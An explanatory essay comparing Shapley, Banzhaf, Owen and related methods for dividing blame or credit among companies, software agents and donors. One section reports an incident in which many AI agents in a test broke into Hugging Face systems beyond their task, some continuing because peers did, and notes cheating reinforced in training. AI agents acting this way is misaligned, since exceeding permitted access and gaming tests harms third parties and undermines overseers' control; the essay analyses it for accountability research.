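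The same problem arises with companies. Suppose a harm requires carelessness by a developer, an operator and a platform, so each owes 1/3. Now suppose the operator is two firms, one that runs the agents and one that secures the network, and the harm required a mistake by both. Each of the four necessary parties now owes 1/4, so the operator's side owes 1/2. The developer and the platform each owe less than before although nobody has behaved differently, which is called the splitting paradox.

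Splitting had the opposite effect on the developer and deployer that had duplicated each other's carelessness. Together they owed less than a single firm would have. Splitting a party tends to lower its side's share if either part would have been enough, and to raise it if both parts were necessary. For example, with a single necessary agent, the agent's side and the operator owe 50 each. With the 700 agents, the agents' side owes 0.1 if any one of them is enough and 99.9 if all are needed.

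If operators paid only their own Shapley share and nobody paid the agents' share, operators would have a reason to split dangerous work into many small pieces and give each indispensable piece to a different agent.

The Banzhaf index is only a partial remedy. In the example with three necessary parties, it gives each party 25. If the operator splits into two firms, each firm gets 12.5, so their combined total is still 25. But the split also halves the figures for the developer and the platform. If the operator splits into three necessary firms, their combined total falls to 18.75.

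### Dividing among groups first

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed another remedy in 1977. The Owen value starts from a list of groups, such as companies under common ownership. The parties again join in random order, but the members of a group always join one directly after another. A party's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over all orders that satisfy this rule.

Let m be the number of groups and g the number of members in party i's own group. H is any set of the other groups, all of whose members have already joined, and S is any set of i's fellow members who have also joined. Then:

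Owen value of i = sum, over every H and every S, of [ |H|! × (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! × (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(H and S with i) − v(H and S) ]

The first bracket is the Shapley weight for the order of the groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for the order within i's group. The members' shares always add up to the Shapley share their group would have as a single party.

The operator and its group of agents can come in only two orders. If the operator comes first, it adds nothing, and one of the agents then adds the 100. If the agents come first, the operator adds the 100. The operator and the agents as a group therefore have a share of 1/2 each, whether one agent is enough or all 700 are needed, and each agent has 1/1,400. Splitting one party into several no longer changes the other parties' shares. For example, if the two firms on the operator's side form a group, they owe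 1/6 each, and the developer and the platform still owe 1/3 each.

Owen's scheme gives up Shapley's symmetry principle. If all 700 agents are needed, each agent makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition as the operator does, yet the operator is assigned 700 times as much responsibility. The scheme requires equal treatment only within a group and between whole groups whose contributions are alike.

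The Owen value can also ignore a group's size. Suppose 600 agents from one company and 100 from another meet on a message board, and we count only the agents as parties. If the attack needs 650 agents, neither group can succeed alone, and each has an Owen share of 50. If it needs 500, the first group can succeed alone, so it has a share of 100 and the second has 0. The ordinary Shapley value gives the groups 85.7 and 14.3 in both situations, because it divides responsibility equally among 700 identical agents. Owen's answer is closer to how we usually think about responsibility, since a company should not be held responsible just because its agents were present, if they made no difference to whether any group of companies could succeed. But many people would hesitate at the equal split when one company sent six times as many agents as the other.

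A court would also need a reason for each grouping. OpenAI reported that an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials. Suppose, again for illustration, that each belonged to a different user, that exposing them was careless, and that any one of them was enough for the attack. If OpenAI and its agents count as one party, the formula for one necessary party gives OpenAI a share of 14/15, or 93.3 out of 100, and each user about 0.5. Grouping the 14 users lowers OpenAI's share to 50 under the Owen value and raises each user's to 3.6. But the users had no control over one another and probably never met, so there is no good reason to group them. There is a better reason to group a company's subsidiaries, or the agents it starts and can stop, because the company controls them all.

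### Are the agents parties at all?

The agents might be treated as parties because their behaviour was not simply OpenAI's plan. They were told to use only the intended flaw and that any other approach would fail the test. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and OpenAI stressed that "no human directed" such actions. Similarly, an employer is not always liable when an employee knowingly does something outside the job.

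The agents also made different choices in similar circumstances. Wijk and colleagues describe one that identified the activity as malicious and took no part. Another, which had played a central part in the attack, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. OpenAI found others that withdrew. Treating all the agents as a single piece of equipment leaves these differences out of the analysis.

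The arguments against giving the agents a share of responsibility are stronger. Agents cannot pay damages, so somebody else has to take on any share given to them, as happened when mock jurors learned that an AI system could bear no fault. OpenAI also influenced how its agents behaved. It found that complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the internal model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced them. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tests fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software setup from its public ChatGPT product. An operator that can change its agents' behaviour this much has a weak claim that their choices are independent of its own.

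One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A director who votes with a unanimous board can make the same excuse, since a single refusal would have changed nothing. But the eleven directors are separate people, while about 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one model, so a change in training that made one copy refuse would probably have made many others refuse too. The realistic alternative to the attack was therefore a different model, different instructions or better monitoring, all of which were up to OpenAI. One could assess the agents' blame as a group, as Friedenberg and Halpern do for fishermen, but only OpenAI could pay compensation or repair the damage.

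For compensation, then, it seems best to treat the agents as part of their operator's conduct, as California has done. Responsibility is then divided between the operator and outsiders, such as the careless users in the example, and the number of agents has no direct effect on the operator's share. If agents from several companies take part, each company is responsible for its own. This does not settle who is responsible when an outsider takes over somebody else's agent, because one party then controls the agent and another owns it.

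Engineers who want to prevent another attack have more reason to look at the agents separately. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent sent about 10 percent of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and that others recruited agents for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test. It would be useful to know how much the attack depended on these few agents. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, probably because of some outside process, and the attack slowed down. We can't tell from the slowdown how much any one coordinator contributed, because the agents that stopped included all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues had identified as well as many ordinary participants, and the attack had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for.

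## Software agents that fail as a team: comparing blame methods by experiment

Researchers can easily rerun a simulation with one agent's behaviour changed to see what difference that agent made, but they can't do this with the July 2026 attack. Triantafyllou and colleagues used small simulated worlds to compare five ways of dividing blame among software agents that make a series of decisions together.

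### Blame for falling short of the best result

In their model, agents act in rounds, and each round earns the team a reward that depends on what all of them did. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the total reward the team can expect, with later rewards counting slightly less. The quantity they divide is the team's inefficiency:

inefficiency = return of the best joint policy − return of the actual joint policy

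They also need a figure for every group S:

gain(S) = highest return if only S had changed its policies − actual return

This is a best-action baseline, and it can blame an agent that broke no rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of two drivers who collide at a junction. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash. The other kept to the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding, so this baseline assigns that driver more of the blame. The researchers accept that a rule-based approach would blame the driver who ran the stop sign, and they see the two approaches as complementary.

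Three of the five methods are familiar: the counterfactual contribution (called marginal contribution in the paper), the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have gained. It limits each group's blame as the core does, but can leave some of the inefficiency unassigned.

The researchers invented average participation. It splits each possible group's gain equally among the members who could make a difference to at least one group. An agent's blame is the sum of its shares divided by the number of possible groups, which is 2ⁿ − 1 for n agents.

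| Principle | Max-efficient rationality | Counterfactual contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the inefficiency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |
| No group blamed for more than it could have gained | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Null party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
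| Strong monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance monotonicity | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker form |

The paper introduces performance monotonicity, which requires that an agent's blame never rise when it switches to a policy that is at least as good for the team and the other agents keep their policies.

### Why a better action can bring more blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null party principle and performance monotonicity together. Their proof uses just one example, with two agents. The version here uses their numbers with an invented story.

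Either of two agents could properly repair a faulty server, which would be worth 2 to the team. Either could instead apply a quick patch, which is worth 0.9 and makes a proper repair impossible. At first, both do nothing. The inefficiency is 2, and the agents are in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 1.

Now suppose agent 1 applies the patch and agent 2 still does nothing. The team does 0.9 better, so its inefficiency falls to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve anything, so its blame is zero under the null party principle. Agent 1 must then take all 1.1 under the efficiency principle, so applying the patch raises its blame from 1 to 1.1 even though the patch helped the team.

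| Method | Both do nothing (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1 patches (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contribution | 2, 2 | 1.1, 0 |
| Shapley and Banzhaf | 1, 1 | 1.1, 0 |
| Average participation | 1, 1 | 0.73, 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | Any split of 2 | 1.1, 0 |

The Shapley value fails this test, even though it satisfies strong monotonicity, because the patch moves agent 1's marginal contributions in opposite directions. The amount agent 1 could have gained alone falls from 2 to 1.1, but the amount it adds to agent 2 rises from 0 to 1.1, because agent 2 can no longer fix the fault without agent 1. Strong monotonicity guarantees that a party's share won't rise only when none of its marginal contributions rises.

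A blame of 1.1 is defensible as an explanation of what went wrong, since the remaining loss is due to agent 1 alone. As a penalty it is perverse, because agent 1 would do better by leaving the server broken. Holmström's result on teams also found a conflict between dividing up the whole and giving good incentives, but it relied on hidden effort, whereas here the judge knows exactly what everybody did. Counterfactual contribution rewards the patch but starts by assigning a total blame of 4 for a loss of 2. Average participation also rewards the patch but leaves about a third of the remaining loss unassigned.

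### Two simulated worlds

In the first experiment, two agents steer one figure across a grid of 64 squares towards a goal. An ordinary square carries a penalty of 0.01, and the most dangerous ones carry a penalty of 0.5. One agent, the mover, chooses each step but sometimes treats high-penalty squares as ordinary. The other, the supervisor, can override a step for a penalty of 0.05, and plans its interventions using an estimate of the mover's reliability.

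When that estimate is correct, the supervisor is doing the best it can for the team, so its blame should be at its lowest. This held under counterfactual contribution and average participation but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index, where a supervisor could reduce its blame by working from a wrong estimate. The problem in the server example therefore also arises when a supervisor misjudges its partner.

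The other experiment tests coordination. Four agents move through a network and choose between an upper and a lower level at each step. They have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The team earns a point if the weights on the lower level reach a threshold, and loses a point otherwise. The four versions have thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10, so success takes at least one, two, three or four agents. All the agents always choose the upper level, and the team always fails. With the whole loss set at 100, the methods assign these totals:

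| Agents needed | Counterfactual contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 125 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 6.7 |

When success requires two or more agents, counterfactual contribution assigns no blame to anyone, as in the fishermen example. Average participation always assigns some blame, but the total is smaller when fewer groups could have succeeded. When all four agents are needed, only one of the 15 possible groups could have earned the points, so the total blame is a fifteenth of the loss.

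Average participation also shows less clearly which agents mattered. In the version with a threshold of 7, the agents weighing 3 and 4 can succeed together, and the one weighing 4 is in every successful group. The Shapley value gives that agent 58.3 and the lightest agent 8.3, while average participation gives them 11.7 and 6.1. The gap is much narrower because the lightest agent gets a full portion for belonging to groups that would have succeeded without it. Average participation gives better incentives than the Shapley value, but the narrower gap is a serious drawback if the aim is to find out what to repair.

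### Doubt about what an agent did

A judge often has only incomplete records of how each agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues call a method Blackstone-consistent if it never gives an agent more blame because of this uncertainty than the agent would get if the judge knew every agent's policy. They named the principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

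One way to do this is to calculate an agent's blame under every set of policies that fits the evidence and assign the lowest figure. Suppose the records fit two accounts of a failure. In the first, agent A's Shapley share is 60 and agent B's is 40, and in the second the shares are reversed. Each agent then gets 40, and 20 remains unassigned.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this in both worlds by adding errors of known size to the estimated policies. Shapley shares based on the best guess typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the errors. They also tried the most favourable joint policy that fits the evidence, which keeps the total from being too high, but an individual agent could still get too much. The Blackstone-consistent version never gave anyone too much blame, but it assigned less of the loss as uncertainty increased. Of the Blackstone-consistent methods,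 average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information, while counterfactual contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when the errors were fairly small.

Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that blaming agents too little can encourage bad behaviour. Leaving some blame unassigned suits punishment better than compensation, because the victim has to bear the unassigned share of the loss.

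### Two cars on an icy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also applies the Shapley value to agents that act over time, but divides the probability of a bad outcome among them. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If neither brakes, they are certain to crash. A car that brakes may still slide into the junction, with a probability of 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

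Neither car brakes. To find the value of a coalition, Mu and Najib assume that the cars outside it do whatever makes a crash least likely, which here means braking:

- Neither car in the coalition: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- Car 1 alone: 0.6
- Car 2 alone: 0.2
- Both cars: 1

The degrees of responsibility are:

car 1: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

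The degrees add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 probability of a crash that nobody could have avoided. Car 1 has the larger degree because it had the better chance of stopping. This seems fair if the ice alone explains the difference, but it would be unfair if car 2's owner had neglected the brakes and the model left out that decision.

Mu and Najib show that their measure satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null party principle. They also claim that responsibility never falls for a broader outcome, provided that outcome is avoidable. A small addition to another of their examples contradicts this. A car can turn left, which is certain to make it late, or right, which makes it late with a probability of 0.2. It turns left, so its responsibility for being late is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Suppose turning left also makes it more than an hour late, and turning right never does. Its responsibility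 for being more than an hour late is then 1 − 0 = 1, which is higher even though the outcome is narrower. The measure is reasonable here, since the car could have ruled out a long delay but not every delay.

They add two tools for designers. One is a formal language for statements such as "car 1's responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.3", together with a procedure for checking whether a system satisfies them. The other is a method for finding strategies that are stable when each agent wants to maximise:

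utility = expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility

Here λ sets how heavily responsibility counts. A strategy is stable if no agent can do better by changing only its own.

An agent's share of responsibility may be smaller than the share of harm it could have prevented, as when two companies split the cost of a harm. If car 1 alone had braked, the probability of a crash would have fallen by 0.8, but car 1's degree of responsibility is only 0.64.

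### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Engineers who build teams of language-model agents usually ask a simpler question, which is which agent made the mistake that caused the task to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, with 184 logs of failed runs by 127 teams. An algorithm designed most of the teams, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and some run to 130 steps.

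Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If there are several, they count the earliest. Three experts labelled the logs by reading them, sometimes visiting the same websites as the agents to see whether the missing information was there. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

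A decisive error is a counterfactual contribution with a tie-break, so it has the same trouble with overdetermination. Suppose one agent looks up the wrong year at step 3, another makes an arithmetic mistake at step 8, and either would have spoiled the answer. Zhang and colleagues' definition assumes that everything after the corrected step also goes right, so step 3 is decisive. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but defines the error by rerunning the team from the corrected step. If the arithmetic mistake then happens again, the run has no decisive error. The Shapley value would split the blame equally, as it did for the two campfires. An engineer needs to fix both mistakes, so a label that names only one is incomplete.

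Zhang and colleagues first tested whether a language model could find the error by itself. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases. Reading the log step by step worked better for finding the exact step, but the model was still right only 14.2 percent of the time. Both figures are averages over both sets of logs, with and without the correct answer to the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent is easier to identify because an agent usually acts several times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

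Newer methods do considerably better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMFA, which starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces back through the information that led to it. A language model marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. This leaves at most four candidate steps. The model then judges, for each, whether repairing it would have prevented the failure.

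Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, uses the internal activations of a language model as it processes the log. They trained ReCast on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the root of the failure.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the method is not given the right answer to the task. CHIEF, an earlier method from 2026, builds a causal graph of the run.

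| Method | Agent, algorithm-designed teams | Step, algorithm-designed teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | – | 32.0 | – | 19.0 |
| CHIEF | 68.8 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 29.3 |
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
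| ReCast | – | 45.4 | – | 33.3 |

EMFA and ReCast are effectively tied on the Magentic-One logs, since the difference is a third of one log. Part of the progress since 2025 comes from better models, because GPT-5.6 Luna, with no special method, found more than twice as many of the steps as GPT-4o did. Neither paper tested a model released after July 2026, so the strongest current models may well score higher.

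Scores on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, are much higher. It has 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), and *BLADE* (2026) notes that it includes failures that researchers caused by inserting an error. ReCast found the right step in 91.4 percent of its test runs, after training on other runs from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, without such training, found it in 63.6 percent. But choosing a step at random is right 25.7 percent of the time, so a typical run must have far fewer steps to choose from. The lower scores on the Magentic-One logs are probably a better guide to how these methods would handle a long failed run by an unfamiliar team.

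All the Who&When scores measure agreement with the experts' labels. Nobody corrected the labelled steps and reran the teams to see whether they would succeed, and EMFA's final check also relies on a model's prediction of what would have happened. These methods can still help an engineer decide where to look first and find patterns across many failures. Even the weak methods of 2025 correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. But the results don't justify making one company pay when its agent has worked with other companies' agents, because EMFA picks the wrong agent in at least a quarter of cases and doesn't determine how the blame should be shared.

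### The cost of trying every coalition

To divide blame rather than just name a culprit, one needs a value for every coalition of agents, and each extra agent doubles the number of coalitions. Four agents have 16 coalitions, counting the empty one, and 20 agents have 1,048,576. Triantafyllou and colleagues needed about two seconds on a laptop to compute the Shapley value for their four-agent network. If every coalition took equally long, 20 agents would take about 37 hours and 30 agents more than four years. The Blackstone-consistent version took 92 seconds with four agents. Mu and Najib prove that their calculation needs only a manageable amount of memory, but it still goes through the coalitions one by one.

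Some cases have shortcuts. In a chain of injuries, it is enough to know the immediate damages. If 700 agents are interchangeable, only the size of a coalition matters, so there are only 701 values to find, one for each size from 0 to 700.

Otherwise, one can estimate Shapley shares by sampling. Draw a random order, add the agents one at a time, record how much each adds, and average over many orders. For an all-or-nothing harm of 100, the typical error in a party's estimated share is:

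standard error = √(share × (100 − share) / number of orders)

For a true share of 66.7, the standard error is 4.7 points after 100 orders and 0.47 after 10,000, however many parties there are. With 20 agents, 1,000 orders require at most 20,000 coalition values instead of a million, and the standard error is never more than 1.6 points. The estimates add up to exactly 100 because the contributions in each order do. Very small shares remain hard to measure. A party whose true share is 1/701 would add the harm in about 14 of 10,000 orders, and chance could easily make that 10 or 18.

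Sampling reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate, but we still have to find out what each one would have done. For language-model agents, this means running the team again, and Jin and colleagues note that the same team can produce very different runs on the same task. The value of a coalition is therefore a probability of failure, which takes many runs to estimate. If two coalitions each fail about half the time, measuring the difference between their failure rates with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes roughly 800 runs of each. Liao and colleagues criticise methods based on repeated runs for their cost.

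A single rerun can also mislead. Suppose a team fails 30 percent of the time. After one failure, an engineer replaces an agent, runs the team again and sees it succeed. The unchanged team also had a 70 percent chance of succeeding on that run, so the result is weak evidence against the agent. The engineer has to run both versions many times. Even then, the comparison shows how much the agent raises the risk of failure in general, and the agent may have had nothing to do with the failure that prompted the test.

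An agent's share of the blame also depends on the baseline the engineer compares it with. If the engineer removes the agent, the team may collapse because nothing passes on its messages, which would make even a useless agent look indispensable. Substituting a stronger model measures how much better the agent could have been, and correcting one step measures the harm done by that step. The surroundings may also have changed since the original run, because websites get updated and files that an agent deleted are gone. A faithful rerun of the July 2026 attack would need a copy of Hugging Face's systems as they were that week, with the same exposed credentials and undiscovered flaws.

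## Donors who fund the same project: counterfactual credit against Shapley credit

Donors and charities have the same trouble dividing credit that courts and engineers have dividing blame. When several of them make a project succeed, each can claim either its counterfactual contribution (counterfactual credit) or its Shapley share (Shapley credit). People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and time, have argued since at least 2018 about which to use. They want the figures mainly to decide what to fund next, so a fair division of credit is of little use to them if it leads to bad grants.

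### Parfit's rescue missions

The argument goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a chapter on mistakes in "moral mathematics". One mistake is the share-of-the-total view, in which people who produce a benefit together each produce an equal share of it. Parfit tested this view on two rescues.

In the First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the lift that could save them works only if at least four people stand on a platform. Four people are on their way. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. On the equal-share view she should join, because her share of the hundred lives would be 20, which is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without her, so the ten people would die unnecessarily.

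In the Second Rescue Mission, only four people can reach the platform, and all four are needed to save a hundred miners. One of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His equal share of the credit for saving the miners is 25 lives, so on this view he should leave, even though the hundred miners would then die.

In each mission the rescuers on the platform are interchangeable, so their Shapley shares are the same as their equal shares. Parfit's objection therefore applies to Shapley credit too:

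| Mission | Shapley credit for joining | Counterfactual credit for joining | Credit for going elsewhere | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 0 | 10 | Elsewhere |
| Second | 25 | 100 | 50 | Join |

Parfit tried to repair the view by adding to a person's share any amount by which their joining raises the other shares, and subtracting any amount by which it lowers them. In the second mission, joining raises the other three shares from 0 to 25 each, so the rescuer's figure becomes 25 + 75 = 100. In the first, joining lowers the other four shares from 25 to 20 each, so the figure is 20 − 20 = 0. Each adjusted figure equals the person's counterfactual contribution. Parfit saw nothing wrong with saying that four people each saved a hundred lives, since each did so with the others' help.

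Parfit also thought it a mistake to look only at single acts. Two people who each fire a fatal shot at a third both act wrongly, because they kill the victim together. He defines the guilty group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the death by all acting differently, which is close to the group version of the but-for test. But he says that someone deciding whether to help has no moral reason to join a group that is already large enough. So a person can share in what a group did even if it would have been sensible to advise them not to join.

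The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) repeats the Second Rescue Mission example, and its author knows of no paper that has defended the share-of-the-total view since Parfit attacked it. But the Shapley value has defenders, partly because of a complaint about charities' annual reports.

### Counting the same donation several times

In the 1990s, teams at the World Health Organization each estimated the deaths from their own disease, and in one poor country the estimates for the four biggest killers added up to more than the total number of deaths. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey (2018), who worked at Charity Science, feared that effective altruist charities were counting donations in the same way. Suppose someone gives $1,000 after learning about effective altruism from one organisation, signing the pledges of two others and consulting a fourth.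 Each of the four spent $500 on this outreach and reports raising $2 for every $1 spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

Whether the reports are wrong depends on what would have happened otherwise. If any one of the four programmes would have been enough, each has a counterfactual credit of zero and should not have claimed the donation. If all four were necessary, every report is correct, because closing any one programme would have saved $500 and lost $1,000. The four programmes still wasted money as a group, so it is a mistake to judge the group by adding up its members' reports. As one commenter pointed out, a group's credit has to be measured separately, by comparison with a world without any of its members.

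Another commenter showed how this affects a grant. One organisation spends $6 on research and another spends $6 on publicising it. Together they raise $10, but neither raises anything alone. If the research will go ahead anyway, a donor should pay for the publicity, since $6 raises $10. If the researchers will work only if they expect publicity, the grant causes $12 of spending to raise $10, and it would be better to fund neither. Each organisation's Shapley credit is $5 in both situations, so by that measure the publicity is never worth $6.

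The same commenter, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thought strictly necessary partners were rare in practice, and that 80,000 Hours seldom claimed more than 30 percent of the impact when someone changed career. A third participant had asked campaign groups how much credit they deserved for a policy change, and found answers like "40%" hard to interpret. He thought it more useful to ask when the change would have happened without them.

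### Sempere's case for the Shapley value

Nuño Sempere argued in *Shapley values* (2019) that donors should maximise Shapley credit instead of counterfactual credit. In his opening example, which comes from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 units each. If both donors fund P, the total is 15, and each has a counterfactual credit of 15 because P fails if either withdraws. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, the total is 20, but each has a counterfactual credit of only 10. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise counterfactual credit will end up with 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley credit is 7.5 each for P and 10 each for Q and R, which favours the better outcome.

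This conclusion assumes that Alice can choose between the two outcomes, but she controls only her own $1,000. The totals for each combination of choices are:

| | Bob funds P | Bob funds R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds Q | 10 | 20 |

If Bob funds R, Alice's counterfactual credit is 10 for Q and 0 for P, so she funds Q. Bob reasons the same way, so the better outcome is stable. The worse outcome is also stable, because if Bob funds P, Alice's credit is 15 for P and 10 for Q. She is then right to fund P, since the total would otherwise fall to 10. The donors get stuck at 15 only if each expects the other to choose P, a coordination problem they could solve by talking to each other. For such cases, Parfit advises asking whether one belongs to a group that could do better together and, if possible, persuading the others.

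Shapley credit has an advantage when the donors can't talk to each other. If both fund P, Alice gets 7.5 in credit and would get 10 by switching to Q, so only the better outcome is stable. The Shapley value removed the bad outcome for the two river polluters in the same way. But if Bob has already paid for half of P and can't get his money back, Alice still switches, and the total value is 10 instead of the 15 they would have produced by funding P together.

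Sempere's next example has the opposite problem. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so neither made a counterfactual difference. Shapley credit gives them half each. Sempere treats harm the same way. If ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage, each gets a tenth of the blame.

Giving each party half the credit seems right for the history of mathematics, but it is a poor guide for a donor. Sempere applies the idea to the Iodine Global Network, which promotes iodised salt. If another organisation would have taken the Network's place, the Network's counterfactual credit is zero and its Shapley credit is half the benefit. A donor who paid for that half would be funding a benefit that would have happened anyway.

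### Leverage and displacement

Funders also react to one another. A grant can draw in money from another funder, which is called leverage, or make another funder withdraw, which effective altruists call funging. A grant's counterfactual impact therefore depends on what everyone else would have done without it. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns against assuming that they would have acted the same way.

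Sempere took two of his examples from that discussion. In one, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, v is $1 million for AMF alone, $200,000 for Gates alone and $1.4 million for both. AMF adds $1 million when it comes first and $1.2 million when it comes after Gates, so its Shapley credit is the average, $1.1 million. Gates gets the remaining $300,000.

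In the other example, AMF's $1 million displaces $500,000 that the British aid department, DFID, would have spent on nets. DFID instead spends that money on something half as valuable. The value v is $1 million for AMF alone, $500,000 for DFID alone and $1.25 million for both.

| Case | Scheme | AMF | Other funder | Sum | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates joins in | Counterfactual | $1.2m | $0.4m | $1.6m | $1.4m |
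| Gates joins in | Shapley | $1.1m | $0.3m | $1.4m | $1.4m |
| DFID withdraws | Counterfactual | $0.75m | $0.25m | $1m | $1.25m |
| DFID withdraws | Shapley | $0.875m | $0.375m | $1.25m | $1.25m |

The Shapley figures have the advantage that they can be published side by side without double counting. But suppose AMF could spend its $1 million on a different programme worth $800,000. DFID would then pay for its share of the nets, and the total would be $1.3 million, $50,000 more than if AMF bought the nets. Counterfactual credit would lead AMF to switch, which is the right choice, because its credit for the nets is only $750,000. Under Shapley credit that figure is $875,000, so AMF would keep buying nets.

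### Dividing a government into ten

In Sempere's last main example, on cost-effectiveness, an Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30 percent of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35 percent. The reminders would achieve nothing without the vaccines, so the state and the charity share the credit for the additional 500,000 people equally. The charity's Shapley credit is 250,000 people, at $0.40 per person.

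Shapley credit doesn't depend on which donor started first. Sempere values this because it stops people from claiming more credit by waiting. Under counterfactual credit, Alice could let Bob pay for his half of a project, take his money as given, and claim the whole benefit for completing it.

The charity's credit does depend on how many parties the government counts as. If ten ministries and agencies are all necessary for the vaccinations, eleven parties share the credit for the additional 500,000 people, and the charity's part falls to about 45,000. Sempere notes that the reminders still look much cheaper per person than the government's work, and seem to do so however one groups the parties. This stops being true if one divides the government further:

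| Necessary government bodies | Charity's Shapley credit (people) | Charity's cost per person | Government's cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | $0.40 | $18.46 |
| 10 | 45,455 | $2.20 | $17.37 |
| 100 | 4,950 | $20.20 | $17.17 |

With 100 bodies, the reminders look like worse value than the government's spending, although they still get half a million more people vaccinated for $100,000. The charity's counterfactual cost is $0.20 per person in every row. Treating the government bodies as one group, as the Owen value does for the agents of one company, would keep the charity's credit at 250,000.

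Sempere also recognises that a donor who compares two causes by Shapley credit could end up choosing the one with fewer necessary parties. If saving a life requires a charity, an evaluator, someone to popularise the cause and a donor with $5,000, the donor's Shapley credit is a quarter of a life, so a life seems to cost $20,000. With 100 necessary parties, it seems to cost $500,000.

### Does Shapley credit maximise the total?

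Sempere claims that if everyone maximises their Shapley credit per dollar, they will together get the most benefit per dollar. In his informal proof, each dollar is a separate party, and the dollars go first to the projects that earn the most Shapley credit per dollar. The proof would work if each project earned a fixed amount of credit, but the credit depends on what other people fund, and a dollar that only duplicates their work still earns some credit.

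A small example shows that the claim is false. Bob is already paying $1,000 for a project worth 10. Alice also has $1,000. She can duplicate his project, which adds nothing, or fund a different one worth 4.

| Alice's choice | Her Shapley credit | Her counterfactual credit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Bob's project | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Fund the other project | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The total is 10 if Alice maximises her Shapley credit and 14 if she maximises her counterfactual credit. Her Shapley credit for duplicating is 5, the average of the 10 she would have added without Bob and the 0 she adds after him. The First Rescue Mission has the same structure, with the fifth rescuer in Alice's place.

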